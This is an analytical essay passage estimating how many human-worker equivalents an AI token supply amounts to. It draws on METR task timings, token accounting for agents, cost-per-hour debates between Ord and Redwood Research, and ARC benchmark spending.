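Even a lab with 100 million AI researchers wouldn't make discoveries in proportion to their number. Aschenbrenner compared that workforce with the few hundred people doing such work at a leading lab. He called the difference a million times more research effort, but expected it to speed up progress only about tenfold. AI researchers need to train models to test their ideas, and having more researchers doesn't give a lab more chips for experiments, so in the worst case most of them would be waiting for results.

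He still considered ten conservative. Colleagues at AI labs told him that a project could cut its computing by a factor of three to ten if researchers avoided bugs and ran only the most informative experiments. He imagined a thousand AI researchers spending the equivalent of a month checking the code before an experiment started. They could also test ideas on small models, as human researchers already do.

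Aschenbrenner thought the best counterargument came from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the labs produce most of the progress on the best models. If extra researchers were so valuable, the academics should contribute more, and Bradbury's explanation is that they lack chips. Aschenbrenner answered that only a few thousand of those academics are comparable to the labs' researchers, that until recently most didn't work on language models, and that they don't know what the labs know. He added that Google DeepMind was rumoured to have far more computing power for experiments than OpenAI but hadn't pulled far ahead.

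His replies show that academics are a poor test case because they lack several things besides chips. The replies don't establish how much a lab would gain from more researchers with the same supply of chips.

Dean's forecast already includes this limit. The imagined company never gives more than about 6% of its computing to AI researchers, because running more would leave too little for experiments, whose share rises from 14% to 35% during 2027. In the first quarter, its 6 million round-the-clock AI workers make progress four times as fast as it would otherwise be. By the last quarter, progress is 2,000 times as fast, although the workforce has grown less than fourfold by the detailed projection. Nearly all of the increase in speed comes from the AI becoming a better researcher, which a headcount based on tokens doesn't measure.

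Steinhardt also listed skill profile, autonomy and the cost of experiments as limits on his figure of 1.8 million years. He described his 2030 model as a "sped-up worker" rather than a sped-up human, since it would be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. He guessed that it could work for the equivalent of several human days before someone had to correct it, so at five times human speed each copy would need attention every several hours. He expected these limits to affect mathematics least, because a mathematician needs no laboratory and can tell when a proof is complete. He thought that people would still choose the experiments and judge the results in machine learning.

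Even a few tasks that AI can't do limit how much it can speed up research. If AI did 70% of a research project instantly and people did the remaining 30% at their old speed, the project would go only 3.3 times faster, however many copies the lab ran. For this reason, Aschenbrenner expected AI to speed up work by only 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 and 2027, and expected the tenfold acceleration only with full automation, around 2028 or 2029.

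METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence on what has happened since. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on its models, computing and staff. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and AI assistance accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. The estimate of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central figure.

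Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that METR's estimates imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. That is within Aschenbrenner's range for the period and five months ahead of *AI 2027*, whose authors had thought only three months earlier that reality was behind schedule. Cotra concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has probably already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic sets that threshold at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to its research.

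Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up progress 1.7-fold is a much bigger achievement than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Aschenbrenner guesses that a million times the effort would bring ten times the progress. If the relationship is a power law, progress grows with the sixth root of effort, and a 1.7-fold acceleration would take about 24 times the effort, as if a lab of 1,000 researchers had hired 23,000 more. If progress instead grew with the cube root of effort, the same acceleration would be equivalent to hiring about 4,000 more.

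Both numbers are estimates from a curve that depends on a single guess. But dividing a tenth of the reference fleet's output by Steinhardt's thought rate would give 7.9 million workers, hundreds of times more than either estimate.

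## Tokens spent per completed task

Researchers can time people on a set of tasks, run an AI on the same tasks and count the tokens it uses, so a forecaster doesn't have to guess how fast people think. If a model uses 600,000 tokens on a task that takes a person two hours, then k, the number of tokens per human-hour, is 300,000. At that rate, and if the model never fails, the reference fleet equals 7.9 million worker-equivalents, a tenth of the count based on clipped inner speech.

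A measured k holds only for work like the tasks in the test. Its value also depends on whether the researchers counted only the tokens the model wrote or all the tokens it processed. This choice can change the estimated number of workers more than fiftyfold.

### METR's timed tasks

Most estimates of this kind rely on METR's figures for how long tasks take humans. METR introduced the time horizon, which uses human working time as a scale for comparing models, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Models were reaching the top of each new benchmark sooner than the last, and researchers had no common scale for models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7.

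In late 2025, METR was testing models on 170 tasks from three sets. HCAST covers software engineering, cybersecurity, AI research and general reasoning. RE-Bench contains harder AI research problems, where scoring well requires experiments and careful use of computing power. SWAA contains short software tasks, useful mainly for measuring older models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained, and a program can score the results.

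METR times the tasks by hiring professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two hours instead of two and a half. For some tasks, METR has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.

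METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires are new to each project, as a freelancer or recent recruit would be. If someone who knew the code could finish an "hour-long" task in 30 minutes, the true k would be twice as high and the fleet would match half as many workers. Leaving out failed human attempts shortens the times, because the hours people spent on tasks they never finished don't count.

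The AI gets six attempts at each task, up to a limit on tokens and time. Some of METR's newest token-use figures are for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025 with a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 40 minutes. METR allowed it 32 million tokens per attempt, METR's highest budget until then, and saw only a modest benefit beyond 5 million. A forecaster who treated these limits as the number of tokens used would overstate k. METR also warns that comparing token totals between models can be misleading because the software that runs each model differs.

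METR's token totals probably include input. METR explains that each action took more tokens because OpenAI's interface for this model couldn't return several candidate responses to one request. Using separate requests repeats the input context without adding output, so the extra tokens were presumably input.

### Epoch AI's seven million workers

Epoch AI took a figure of 100,000 to 1 million tokens from METR's study for GPT-5 to do a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day equal 2.4 million to 24 million workers. At the human thought rate of 380 words a minute, a day takes only about 240,000 tokens, which gives 80 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches to get a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

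The two exchange rates alone would give a range of 2.4 million to 80 million. Uncertainty about the supply helps explain the higher upper limit, because 100 trillion tokens a day, the top of the chip-based estimate, would equal more than 400 million workers at the thought rate. The lower limit of 400,000 is more surprising, because a supply of 10 trillion tokens a day would equal that few workers only if each day of work took 25 million tokens, three times the top of the GPT-5 range.

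Epoch AI mixed the rates because it was unsure how many human tokens equal one GPT-5 token, and its translation example shows how much the answer can vary between tasks. If a translator produces 300 words an hour, a model that translates directly would write about 400 tokens to do the same work. That hour counts as 30,000 tokens at the thought rate and at least 100,000 at the rate from METR's tasks, so both rates greatly underestimate how many translators the model's output equals.

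Mixing the two rates is reasonable when both are guesses at the same unknown number, which is roughly true of work that nobody has measured. For software, though, once researchers have counted the tokens GPT-5 spends on an hour of programming, the speed of a programmer's inner speech doesn't affect how many such hours the fleet can supply.

The thought rate seems to have had little effect on Epoch AI's median of 7 million workers, which is close to the geometric midpoint of the task-based range, about 7.5 million. The median is therefore best read as an estimate for software work, with an interval widened to allow for other kinds of work.

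The average for a mixture of jobs should be in tokens per human-hour, weighted by the hours each job takes. If half of a company's hours go to translation, at 400 tokens per human-hour, and half to programming, at 316,000 (the middle of the GPT-5 range), the average is 158,200, and the fleet could do the work of 15 million people.

Averaging the numbers of workers would give a very different answer. The fleet could replace 5.9 billion translators or 7.5 million programmers, so the average would be about 3 billion workers. Half of them would have to be programmers, far more than the fleet could supply. Even if half the work took almost no tokens, the fleet could do only about twice as much as if all of it were programming.

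### Aschenbrenner's researchers at the measured rate

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner converts a trillion tokens an hour into about 170 million researchers working around the clock. GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens per hour of human work, and at that rate the same supply equals only 1 million to 10 million researchers. Setting aside half the chips for experiments, as he does, leaves 500,000 to 5 million, compared with his 100 million.

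His broader argument still holds after this correction. Even 500,000 researchers working around the clock would do as much work as 1.5 million people working eight-hour days, which is 150 times the combined staff of the leading labs. But the correction assumes that GPT-5's token use on software tasks applies to a later model doing research. Research may take more tokens per hour than programming, and a better model may need fewer tokens for the same job.

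### Counting what an agent re-reads

An agent re-reads its whole record at every step, and each action adds to the record, so its input grows quickly over a run. Caching makes the re-reading cheaper but, as *FlowPlan* (2026) points out, doesn't reduce the number of tokens the model processes.

Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code. At each of 20 steps, it writes 500 tokens, and a tool returns 1,500 more. The model reads 10,000 tokens at the first step, 12,000 at the second and 48,000 at the last. Over the run, it writes 10,000 tokens and reads 580,000. Of the tokens it reads, 48,000 are new and 532,000 are cached.

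If this run does an hour of human work, the number of workers in the reference fleet depends on the tokens the forecaster counts:

| Tokens counted | Tokens per human-hour | Worker-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 10,000 | 238 million |
| Output and fresh input | 58,000 | 41 million |
| Everything processed | 590,000 | 4 million |
| Everything, weighted by price | 25,000 | 95 million |

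The fleet's 19 trillion tokens are all output, so dividing them by the agent's combined input and output tokens per task gives far too few workers. Dividing by output tokens alone gives too many, because it ignores that processing input reduces how much output the chips can produce.

The last row weights tokens by price, as a guide to how much computing each kind takes. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model costs $20 per million tokens for output, $4 for input and $0.20 for cache reads. A fresh input token therefore counts as a fifth of an output token, and a cached one as a hundredth. These weights are approximate because companies also set prices for commercial reasons.

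Epoch AI's estimate may count input tokens as output. It priced GPT-5's 100,000 to 1 million tokens at the output rate, but if METR's totals for GPT-5 also include input, much of that range is text the model re-read. The fleet would then equal more workers than the estimated 2.4 million to 24 million, perhaps many times more. METR's public data give only one total per attempt, so they don't show whether input is included.

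Re-reading also makes one long task more expensive than several short ones. Eight separate runs like the example would process 4.7 million tokens. A single run of 160 steps would write the same 80,000 tokens but process 27 million, because by the end it would re-read more than 300,000 tokens at every step. At Anthropic's prices, it would cost about twice as much as the eight short runs. Epoch AI multiplied the tokens for a one-hour task by eight, which suits a day of small jobs better than a day spent on one hard problem. Agents often summarise their records when these get too long, which limits the re-reading.

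### What coding agents read and write

Real agents can re-read more than the one in the example. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent processed 993 million tokens, of which 94.8% were cache reads and 0.36% were output, so it re-read about 260 tokens for each one it wrote.

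Most of the tokens the agent re-read came from earlier tasks, because the engineer often kept one conversation open for many tasks and the record of all of them stayed in context. In longer sessions, the cached context grew from about 70,000 to 372,000 tokens per step, but within a single task it grew only 1.4-fold.

At Opus 5.5's prices, the ten weeks would cost 6.3 times as much as the output alone. If the reference fleet worked this way, and price were roughly proportional to computing used, it would write about 3 trillion tokens a day instead of 19 trillion.

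Even that may be too generous, because the model must read the stored context for every token it generates. Vartziotis and colleagues calculated that cached context accounted for about 85% of the energy used, whereas it accounts for only about 41% of the cost at Opus 5.5's prices. They had checked their energy model only on requests about a hundredth as long, so the 85% is uncertain.

The study also found that when the agent handed a job to a second copy of the model, the main log recorded only the last of the second copy's steps. This understated the tokens for these jobs tenfold. Anyone who measures k from such logs could miss most of the delegated work.

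Usage over the ten weeks averaged about 20 million tokens per weekday, including 72,000 output tokens. This doesn't measure k, because the study doesn't estimate how long the engineer would have taken without the agent.

Other agents read much less for each token they write. *Tokenomics* (Salim, Latendresse and colleagues, 2026) studied a system in which several agents share the work of designing, writing and reviewing a program. Input made up 54% of its tokens, and output, including reasoning, made up 46%. A conversion factor from one engineer's sessions would be badly wrong for that system.

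*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared token use on 500 real software problems with expert estimates of how long each would take a professional developer. Eight models attempted each problem four times. Problems with longer estimates tended to use more tokens, but the relationship was weak. About 7% of the problems rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated over an hour, and 11% of those rated over an hour used fewer than the average problem rated under 15 minutes.

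Token use also varied between models, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 averaging over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. When the same model repeated a problem, its longest run typically used twice as many tokens as its shortest, and could use up to thirty times as many. A forecaster can use k as an average for one model over many tasks, but it is a poor guide to any single task.

According to Milkweed's blog post *Compute as People*, agents in METR's RE-Bench used about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens in each eight-hour run, the same 58 to 1 ratio as in the 20-step example. If each run were worth a day of human work, which is only an assumption, the fleet would equal 38 million workers when counting only output tokens and 640,000 when counting all tokens.

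### Estimates for a day of office work

*AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference demand*, a post on the EA Forum, a website for people interested in effective altruism, originally assumed about 140 million tokens for an eight-hour day of human work in 2026. A commenter, Mo Putera, gave the post's range as 40 million to 1,300 million and argued that 7 million to 30 million was more realistic. The post has since adopted most of this correction and now uses about 12 million.

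Putera estimated the figure from spending rather than counting tokens. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, published what its analysts spent on Claude Opus 4.7 for jobs such as building financial models, making charts and analysing company earnings. Putera estimated by eye that eight hours of this work cost $7 to $30, then divided by the firm's average price of about $1 per million tokens. The human hours are also less certain than METR's, because the firm estimated its own staff's time.

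The average price is low because most of the tokens are cached input. SemiAnalysis's own use of Claude Code involved about 300 input tokens per output token. If the analysts' work had the same ratio, 7 million to 30 million tokens would include only 23,000 to 100,000 output tokens, less than half of what a person would think in a day at 380 words a minute.

Opus 4.7's list price was $25 per million output tokens, so the average token, at $1 per million, cost a twenty-fifth as much as an output token. The table shows how many workers the reference fleet equals with and without this adjustment.

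| Estimate | Tokens per eight-hour day | Workers, counting every token as output | Workers, weighting tokens by price |
|---|---|---|---|
| The post's original range | 40–1,300 million | 15,000–475,000 | 370,000–12 million |
| The post's revised estimate | 12 million | 1.6 million | 40 million |
| Putera | 7–30 million | 630,000–2.7 million | 16–68 million |

The price-weighted column is more accurate because the fleet's tokens are all output. But using it means assuming that a token from Opus 4.7 takes as much computing as one from GPT-5, although GPT-5's output cost only $10 per million tokens. At that price, the fleet's daily output would be worth $190 million. Dividing this by $7 to $30 per worker gives 6 million to 27 million workers, which overlaps with Epoch AI's task-based range.

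Financial charts and dashboards may also be unusually easy work for an AI. Putera and the post's author expect jobs that depend on judgment and background knowledge to take many more tokens, and the author thinks harder work could require tens or hundreds of millions a day. Research is probably closer to this harder work. If a day of research took 100 million tokens at the same average price of $1 per million, the $190 million would pay for 1.9 million researchers.

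Milkweed also worked from prices, but converted them into chips instead of tokens. On METR's tasks, about $80 of model use replaced 13 hours of human labour, or roughly $6 an hour. Amazon charged twice that to rent an H100 for an hour, so each chip could do two hours of human work per hour. The 480,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI used to run its models would then equal 960,000 people working around the clock, or 2.9 million on eight-hour days.

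Milkweed applied the same rate to a world supply of about 4 million H100-equivalents and got 8 million workers, or about 1% of the world's billion knowledge workers. Those 8 million work 24 hours a day, so they would equal 24 million people working eight-hour days, or 2.4%. The result also depends heavily on the rental price. If an H100 cost $3 an hour instead of about $12, the $6 would pay for two hours of chip time instead of half an hour, and OpenAI's chips would equal about 720,000 workers.

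## Whether longer reasoning makes each hour of work dearer

A model often does better when it uses more tokens on a task, so the number of tokens per human-hour, k, depends partly on how much a lab is willing to spend. k may also rise with the length of the task, in which case using a k measured on short tasks overestimates the number of researcher-equivalents.

### Where the extra tokens come from

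The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), estimates that the tokens a model generates per task have grown about 100,000-fold in the seven years since GPT-2. Much of that growth reflects longer tasks. GPT-2 could do software tasks that take a person a few seconds, while the best models of late 2025 could do half of those that take a few hours. If task length grew 3,200-fold, from three seconds to 160 minutes, then tokens per human-hour grew only about 30-fold. This figure is rough, but it falls within Thompson's range of a 10- to 40-fold increase in tokens per query for reasoning models.

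Before answering, reasoning models try an approach, check it, and go back if it fails. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and makes longer reasoning more productive.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes how Ord compared extra training with extra reasoning, using charts OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, 100 times as much computing for reasoning raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, a lab would need about 10,000 times more training to match the gain from 100 times more reasoning. Epoch AI is cautious about the 10,000 figure because OpenAI left the numbers off the computing axis and better training methods can change the slope.

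The comparison matters for counting workers because a lab trains a model once, but reasoning uses up part of the token supply every time the model does a task.

A lab can also run a model on the same problem many times in parallel and keep the most common answer or the highest-scoring one. Agents on harder tasks usually get larger budgets, so they take more steps and re-read a longer record at each one.

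### OpenAI's o3 and the ARC puzzles

The best-known example of parallel attempts is the December 2024 result for OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are easy for most people but were very hard for earlier models. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzles, ran a preview version of o3 on 100 private ones, first with six attempts at each and then with 1,024 (*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024).

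| | 6 attempts per puzzle | 1,024 attempts per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens, all 100 puzzles | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Tokens per attempt | 56,000 | 56,000 |
| Minutes per puzzle | 1.3 | 13.8 |
| Cost per puzzle | $27 | $4,560 |
| Worker-equivalents in the reference fleet | 447,000 | 3,000 |

The totals of 33.5 million and 5.7 billion tokens cover all 100 puzzles, so treating either as the figure for one puzzle would overstate k a hundredfold. The whole increase came from making more attempts, because each attempt used about the same number of tokens at both settings. With 170 times as many tokens, o3 solved about 12 more puzzles, which works out to roughly 480 million extra tokens per additional puzzle solved.

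The bottom row assumes that a person takes five minutes per puzzle, which is only a guess, and that all the tokens are output. The fleet's headcount falls about 150-fold between the two columns, although the model and the puzzles are the same.

ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle, so o3 at its lower setting cost five times as much as a person, and at its higher setting about 900 times as much. The o3 costs use the price of o3-pro, a later model, at $80 per million tokens. The o3 version that OpenAI released in April 2025 differed from the one tested.

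Models now score higher for far less money. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 98% on the same test at $0.52 per puzzle. That is about a tenth of what people were paid, and o3 at the higher setting cost nearly 9,000 times as much.

The advantage of heavy spending was also short-lived on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles. In December 2025, according to ARC Prize, the best commercial model scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. A system that had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly refine its answers scored 54%, but cost $30 per puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored 77% at $0.96 per puzzle.

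### When more reasoning saves tokens

More reasoning doesn't always improve the answer. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported in 2025 that on some ARC puzzles, o3 used more tokens at its high setting without doing better. The ARC Prize Foundation recommended the medium setting for users who cared about cost. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model scored 97.5% on the original puzzles at both its "High" and "Max" settings. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it scored 88.3% at High and 90.4% at Max.

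Longer reasoning lowers the total cost of some agent work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes tests on games whose rules and goal the model has to work out by playing. With ARC Prize's standard software, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. A likely reason is that a model that reasons longer about each move needs fewer moves, and so sends fewer requests.

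The software around the model also made a large difference. When ARC Prize used software that preserved Astra's reasoning between requests, the best score rose to 99.9%, at a cost of about $19,000. On games that Astra solved with both this and the standard software, it used 49% fewer total tokens with the reasoning preserved. If a forecaster had measured k with the standard software, switching to the software that preserved reasoning would have roughly doubled the number of workers.

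Companies also train models to reason more concisely. OpenAI reported that, with both models at medium effort, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did better than its predecessor on a standard set of software problems and used 30% fewer reasoning tokens. In the same announcement, OpenAI introduced an "Extra High" setting that reasons for longer, so customers who choose a higher setting can lose that saving.

### Ord's hourly rates

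To find out whether longer tasks cost more per hour, Ord asked METR what its tests had cost. METR replied that its total spending would be misleading, because it runs each model until extra tokens stop helping, and sometimes far longer. So Ord used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that plots each model's 50% time horizon against the budget per task.

Both axes of the chart are logarithmic. An engineer costs about eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task, so the human results lie close to a straight line with a slope of one. Any other constant hourly cost is a parallel line, with lower rates further to the left. A model's curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens.

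For each model, Ord drew the line for the lowest hourly cost that touched the model's curve. He called the point where they met the model's sweet spot, because the cost per hour rises beyond it. Costs at the sweet spot ranged from about $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3. The human engineers' lowest rate was $120 an hour.

Hourly costs were much higher near the limit of what each model could do. Grok 4's rate rose from $0.40 an hour to $13 at the point where its curve flattened out. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, so its cost per task rose about 25-fold, from about $10 to $240, for tasks 2.7 times as long. On tasks of an hour and a half, its full horizon, o3 cost $350 an hour, almost three times as much as the engineer, and still failed half the time.

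Ord marked a saturation point on each curve to compare models near their limits. At this point, a 10% increase in cost lengthens the horizon by only 1%, a threshold he acknowledged is somewhat arbitrary. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both their sweet spots and their saturation points.

He concluded that there was moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and that METR's trend partly depended on spending that couldn't keep growing. If that's right, a model might be able to do week-long tasks some time before anyone can afford to run it on them.

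Ord was suspicious of the OpenAI figures because METR had estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, a particularly expensive model. He thought the true costs might be several times lower. A later chart, from METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, shows tokens instead of dollars. OpenAI's reasoning models are closer to the others on that chart, which supports his suspicion, but models with longer horizons still tend to use more tokens. With small token budgets, o1 did better than o3 or GPT-5.

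The evidence has other weaknesses. The chart covers only some of METR's models, and Ord didn't calculate trend lines or plot hourly cost against release date. Some curves jump at the end because the model didn't give its answer until then, which makes it hard to say where they flatten. Ord later commented that the data were enough to raise the question but not to answer it.

### Larger tasks or heavier spending

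The bill per task can rise without AI getting more expensive relative to people. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) points out that models may be using more tokens because they are doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them. The cost of an hour's work goes up only if models use more tokens for the same amount of human work.

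Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, expects every model to have a range in which doubling the budget roughly doubles the length of task it can do. Within that range, k stays about the same. Beyond it, the model needs more and more tokens for each extra hour of work. A better model has a longer range, so it can do larger tasks at the same cost per hour.

Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, though it illustrates the idea with invented data. It allows for exceptions, such as the AI systems that reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably used much more compute relative to the cost of a person.

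Outside the efficient range, the number of worker-equivalents can fall quickly. Redwood Research suggests that in some fields, especially those where answers are easy to check, a model might need eight times as much computing to double its horizon. Each doubling of task length would then multiply k by four. If k were 300,000 for a one-hour task at the edge of the efficient range, it would be 1.2 million for a two-hour task and 19.2 million for an eight-hour one. The reference fleet would fall from 7.9 million worker-equivalents on one-hour tasks to 124,000 on eight-hour tasks.

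### The reply to Ord

A more detailed reply, also published on Redwood Research's blog, uses METR's records of individual attempts. For each successful attempt, its author divided the cost of the model's tokens by the cost of having a person do the same task. The author then took each model's median ratio on tasks about 0.8 to 1.3 times as long as the model's 50% time horizon.

For current frontier models, the ratio was roughly 3%. It showed no upward trend from one model to the next, even as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Among successful attempts, longer tasks did not have higher ratios than shorter ones, and if anything their ratios were lower.

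The author also tested what would happen if companies capped spending at a fixed fraction of human cost. With a cap of 1/32, a model could spend at most $7.50 on a task for which an engineer would charge $240. The author multiplied the chance that a model would complete a task by the chance that a successful attempt would stay under the cap, and found the longest task for which the product was at least 50%.

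From 2024 onwards, this affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was capped at a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of human cost, or not capped at all. The tighter caps ruled out some models, but enough recent ones met them to keep the trend going. If progress had depended mainly on heavy spending, the tight caps should have slowed it considerably.

The reply also explains why Ord got such different results. He defined hourly cost as the cost of a task at the model's horizon divided by the task's length. But METR's chart shows the maximum budget per task, which most attempts may not use up. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to a model's results on tasks of all lengths and finding where it crosses 50%. A few extra successes on very long tasks can therefore raise the horizon, even when it is only two hours.

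Suppose a model can do two-hour tasks for $2 each. Raising its maximum budget from $2 to $20 lets it finish a few eight-hour tasks, and its 50% time horizon goes from an hour and a half to two hours. Ord's method divides $20 by two hours and gets $10 an hour, although the model still does two-hour tasks for $1 an hour.

Similarly, once GPT-5's budget passed $10, most of the growth in its horizon came from successes on tasks of 4 to 16 hours. Its successful attempts at tasks of 1 to 2 hours had a median cost of only $1.29. In the reply, a version of Ord's method applied to newer data gave hourly costs of $5 to $59 across the models, 9 to 64 times the median cost of successful attempts near their horizons. The error varies so much between models that the method could also produce a misleading trend.

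This objection is strong, but the reply's figures probably understate the cost of ordinary work. Models may succeed mainly on tasks that happen to need few tokens, so the successful attempts would use fewer tokens than ordinary work does. The author acknowledges this and thinks it probably explains why the ratios fell as tasks got longer.

One check used the 80% time horizon, where models complete most tasks, leaving less room for such selection. Models still cost less than humans, and the ratios still had no upward trend, although o1-preview and o1 were notably more expensive. A second check included failed attempts. This raised the median ratios for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed attempts are also expensive, but made little difference for most other models. Including failures doesn't remove the selection problem, because the cost of a failed attempt doesn't show how much a successful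 one would have cost.

The dollar figures also depend on the author's assumption that GPT-5 used equal amounts of input and output, because METR's totals don't separate the two. *GPT-5 Medium (August 2025)*, a page of Princeton's HAL leaderboard, lists GPT-5 at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, an average of about $5.63. If GPT-5 read far more than it wrote, as coding agents usually do, the true costs would be lower. The author compared the estimates with the exact costs METR had recorded for a few tasks and found them reasonably close.

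The reply's analysis of the trend is more convincing than Ord's because it uses the cost of each attempt and includes more models, including newer ones. The reply's 3% estimate is less secure because it applies to tasks a model has already succeeded at. Ord commented on a draft but doesn't seem to have published a response.

Both analyses also rely on METR's tests, in which models try to complete tasks without trying to save money, so a company that cared about cost might do the same work for less. METR's software differed between models, but those differences would have to change costs several-fold to hide a clear trend.

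### The two estimates as numbers of workers

The reference fleet's daily output is worth $190 million at GPT-5's price of $10 per million output tokens. If an hour of human work costs c dollars in tokens, the number of worker-equivalents, before any allowance for failures, is:

W = $190 million / (8 × c)

Here is the result for each estimate of the hourly cost:

| Estimate | Cost per human-hour | Output tokens that this buys | Worker-equivalents |
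|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, GPT-5 on two-hour tasks | $120 | 12 million | 198,000 |
| The same, if the price was five times too high | $24 | 2.4 million | 990,000 |
| Ord, GPT-5 on 45-minute tasks | $13 | 1.3 million | 1.8 million |
| Reply, 3% of an engineer's $120 | $3.60 | 360,000 | 6.6 million |
| Reply, GPT-5's successes on tasks of about 1.5 hours | $0.86 | 86,000 | 28 million |

The highest count is 140 times the lowest, though both are for GPT-5 on tasks of similar length. If METR's provisional price was five times too high (one reading of Ord's "several times"), correcting it reduces the gap to 28-fold. That is within the 9- to 64-fold error that the reply attributes to Ord's method, so the two problems together could explain the whole disagreement.

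The $1.29 also agrees fairly well with Epoch AI's range of 100,000 to 1 million tokens per human-hour. At an average of $5.63 per million tokens, $1.29 buys about 229,000 tokens, or 153,000 per hour of a 1.5-hour task. The fleet's count here is higher than the 15.5 million implied by 153,000 tokens per hour, because the price reflects that some of those tokens are cheaper input.

The count of 28 million is still too high for a typical mix of work, because it covers only successful attempts. If half the attempts failed and each failure cost as much as a success, the count would fall to 14 million. Ord models failure rates separately, but his $240 for a two-hour task is a maximum, so the average attempt cost less and the fleet could make more attempts than the table implies.

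For software tasks that GPT-5 could do reliably, a count of several million is more plausible than 198,000. The lower number applies better when a lab spends as much on tokens as it would on an engineer, which it might do if AI worked faster or produced better results. Raising the cost ratio from 3% to 100% would reduce the number of workers 33-fold, even if the extra spending made each one much more useful.

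A count of researcher-equivalents is less certain than a count of programmer-equivalents, because many research projects take weeks and the models in these data have horizons of only a few hours. The reply shows that new models have done longer tasks without a rise in relative cost, but not that a lab could use one of them at the same cost per hour on a project many times longer than its horizon.

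### How quickly a high cost falls

Ord's comparison covers models that were among the best available when they came out, and the first model that can do a task is usually expensive to use. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability then falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. Costs fall because developers train smaller models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, run models more efficiently and buy chips that do more computing per dollar.

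In Epoch AI's example, using AI to copy the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 at first, and might cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that. If Ord's $120 an hour fell 5- to 10-fold in a year, the $190 million would pay for 1 million to 2 million workers instead of 198,000.

This decline could slow. Models below a certain size may never be good general agents, however well developers train them. Small models trained to imitate larger ones also tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, so the falling cost of a given benchmark score may overstate how quickly useful labour is getting cheaper.

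Part of the saving can also come from using fewer tokens, even if each one costs more. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Token use fell almost ninefold, but the cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 token cost nearly three times as much.

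If the higher price reflected more computation per token, a lab that switched from o4-mini to GPT-5.2 would get only about a third as many tokens from the same chips. A forecaster who updated k but kept the supply at 19 trillion tokens a day would count nearly nine times as many workers as before, but the chips could support only about three times as many.

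## Comparing AI and human results on the same work

A program can mark METR's timed tasks and most of the other tests behind the token counts. It can't mark most professional work, and a report that an AI finishes can still be worse than a good employee's. A third way to count AI workers is to give people and AI systems the same assignments, have someone judge the results, and treat the AI as equal to a worker wherever it does at least as well. The judging gives a success rate, p, and the AI's bill gives a cost per human-hour, so this method can also produce a headcount.

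### Office work, judged blind

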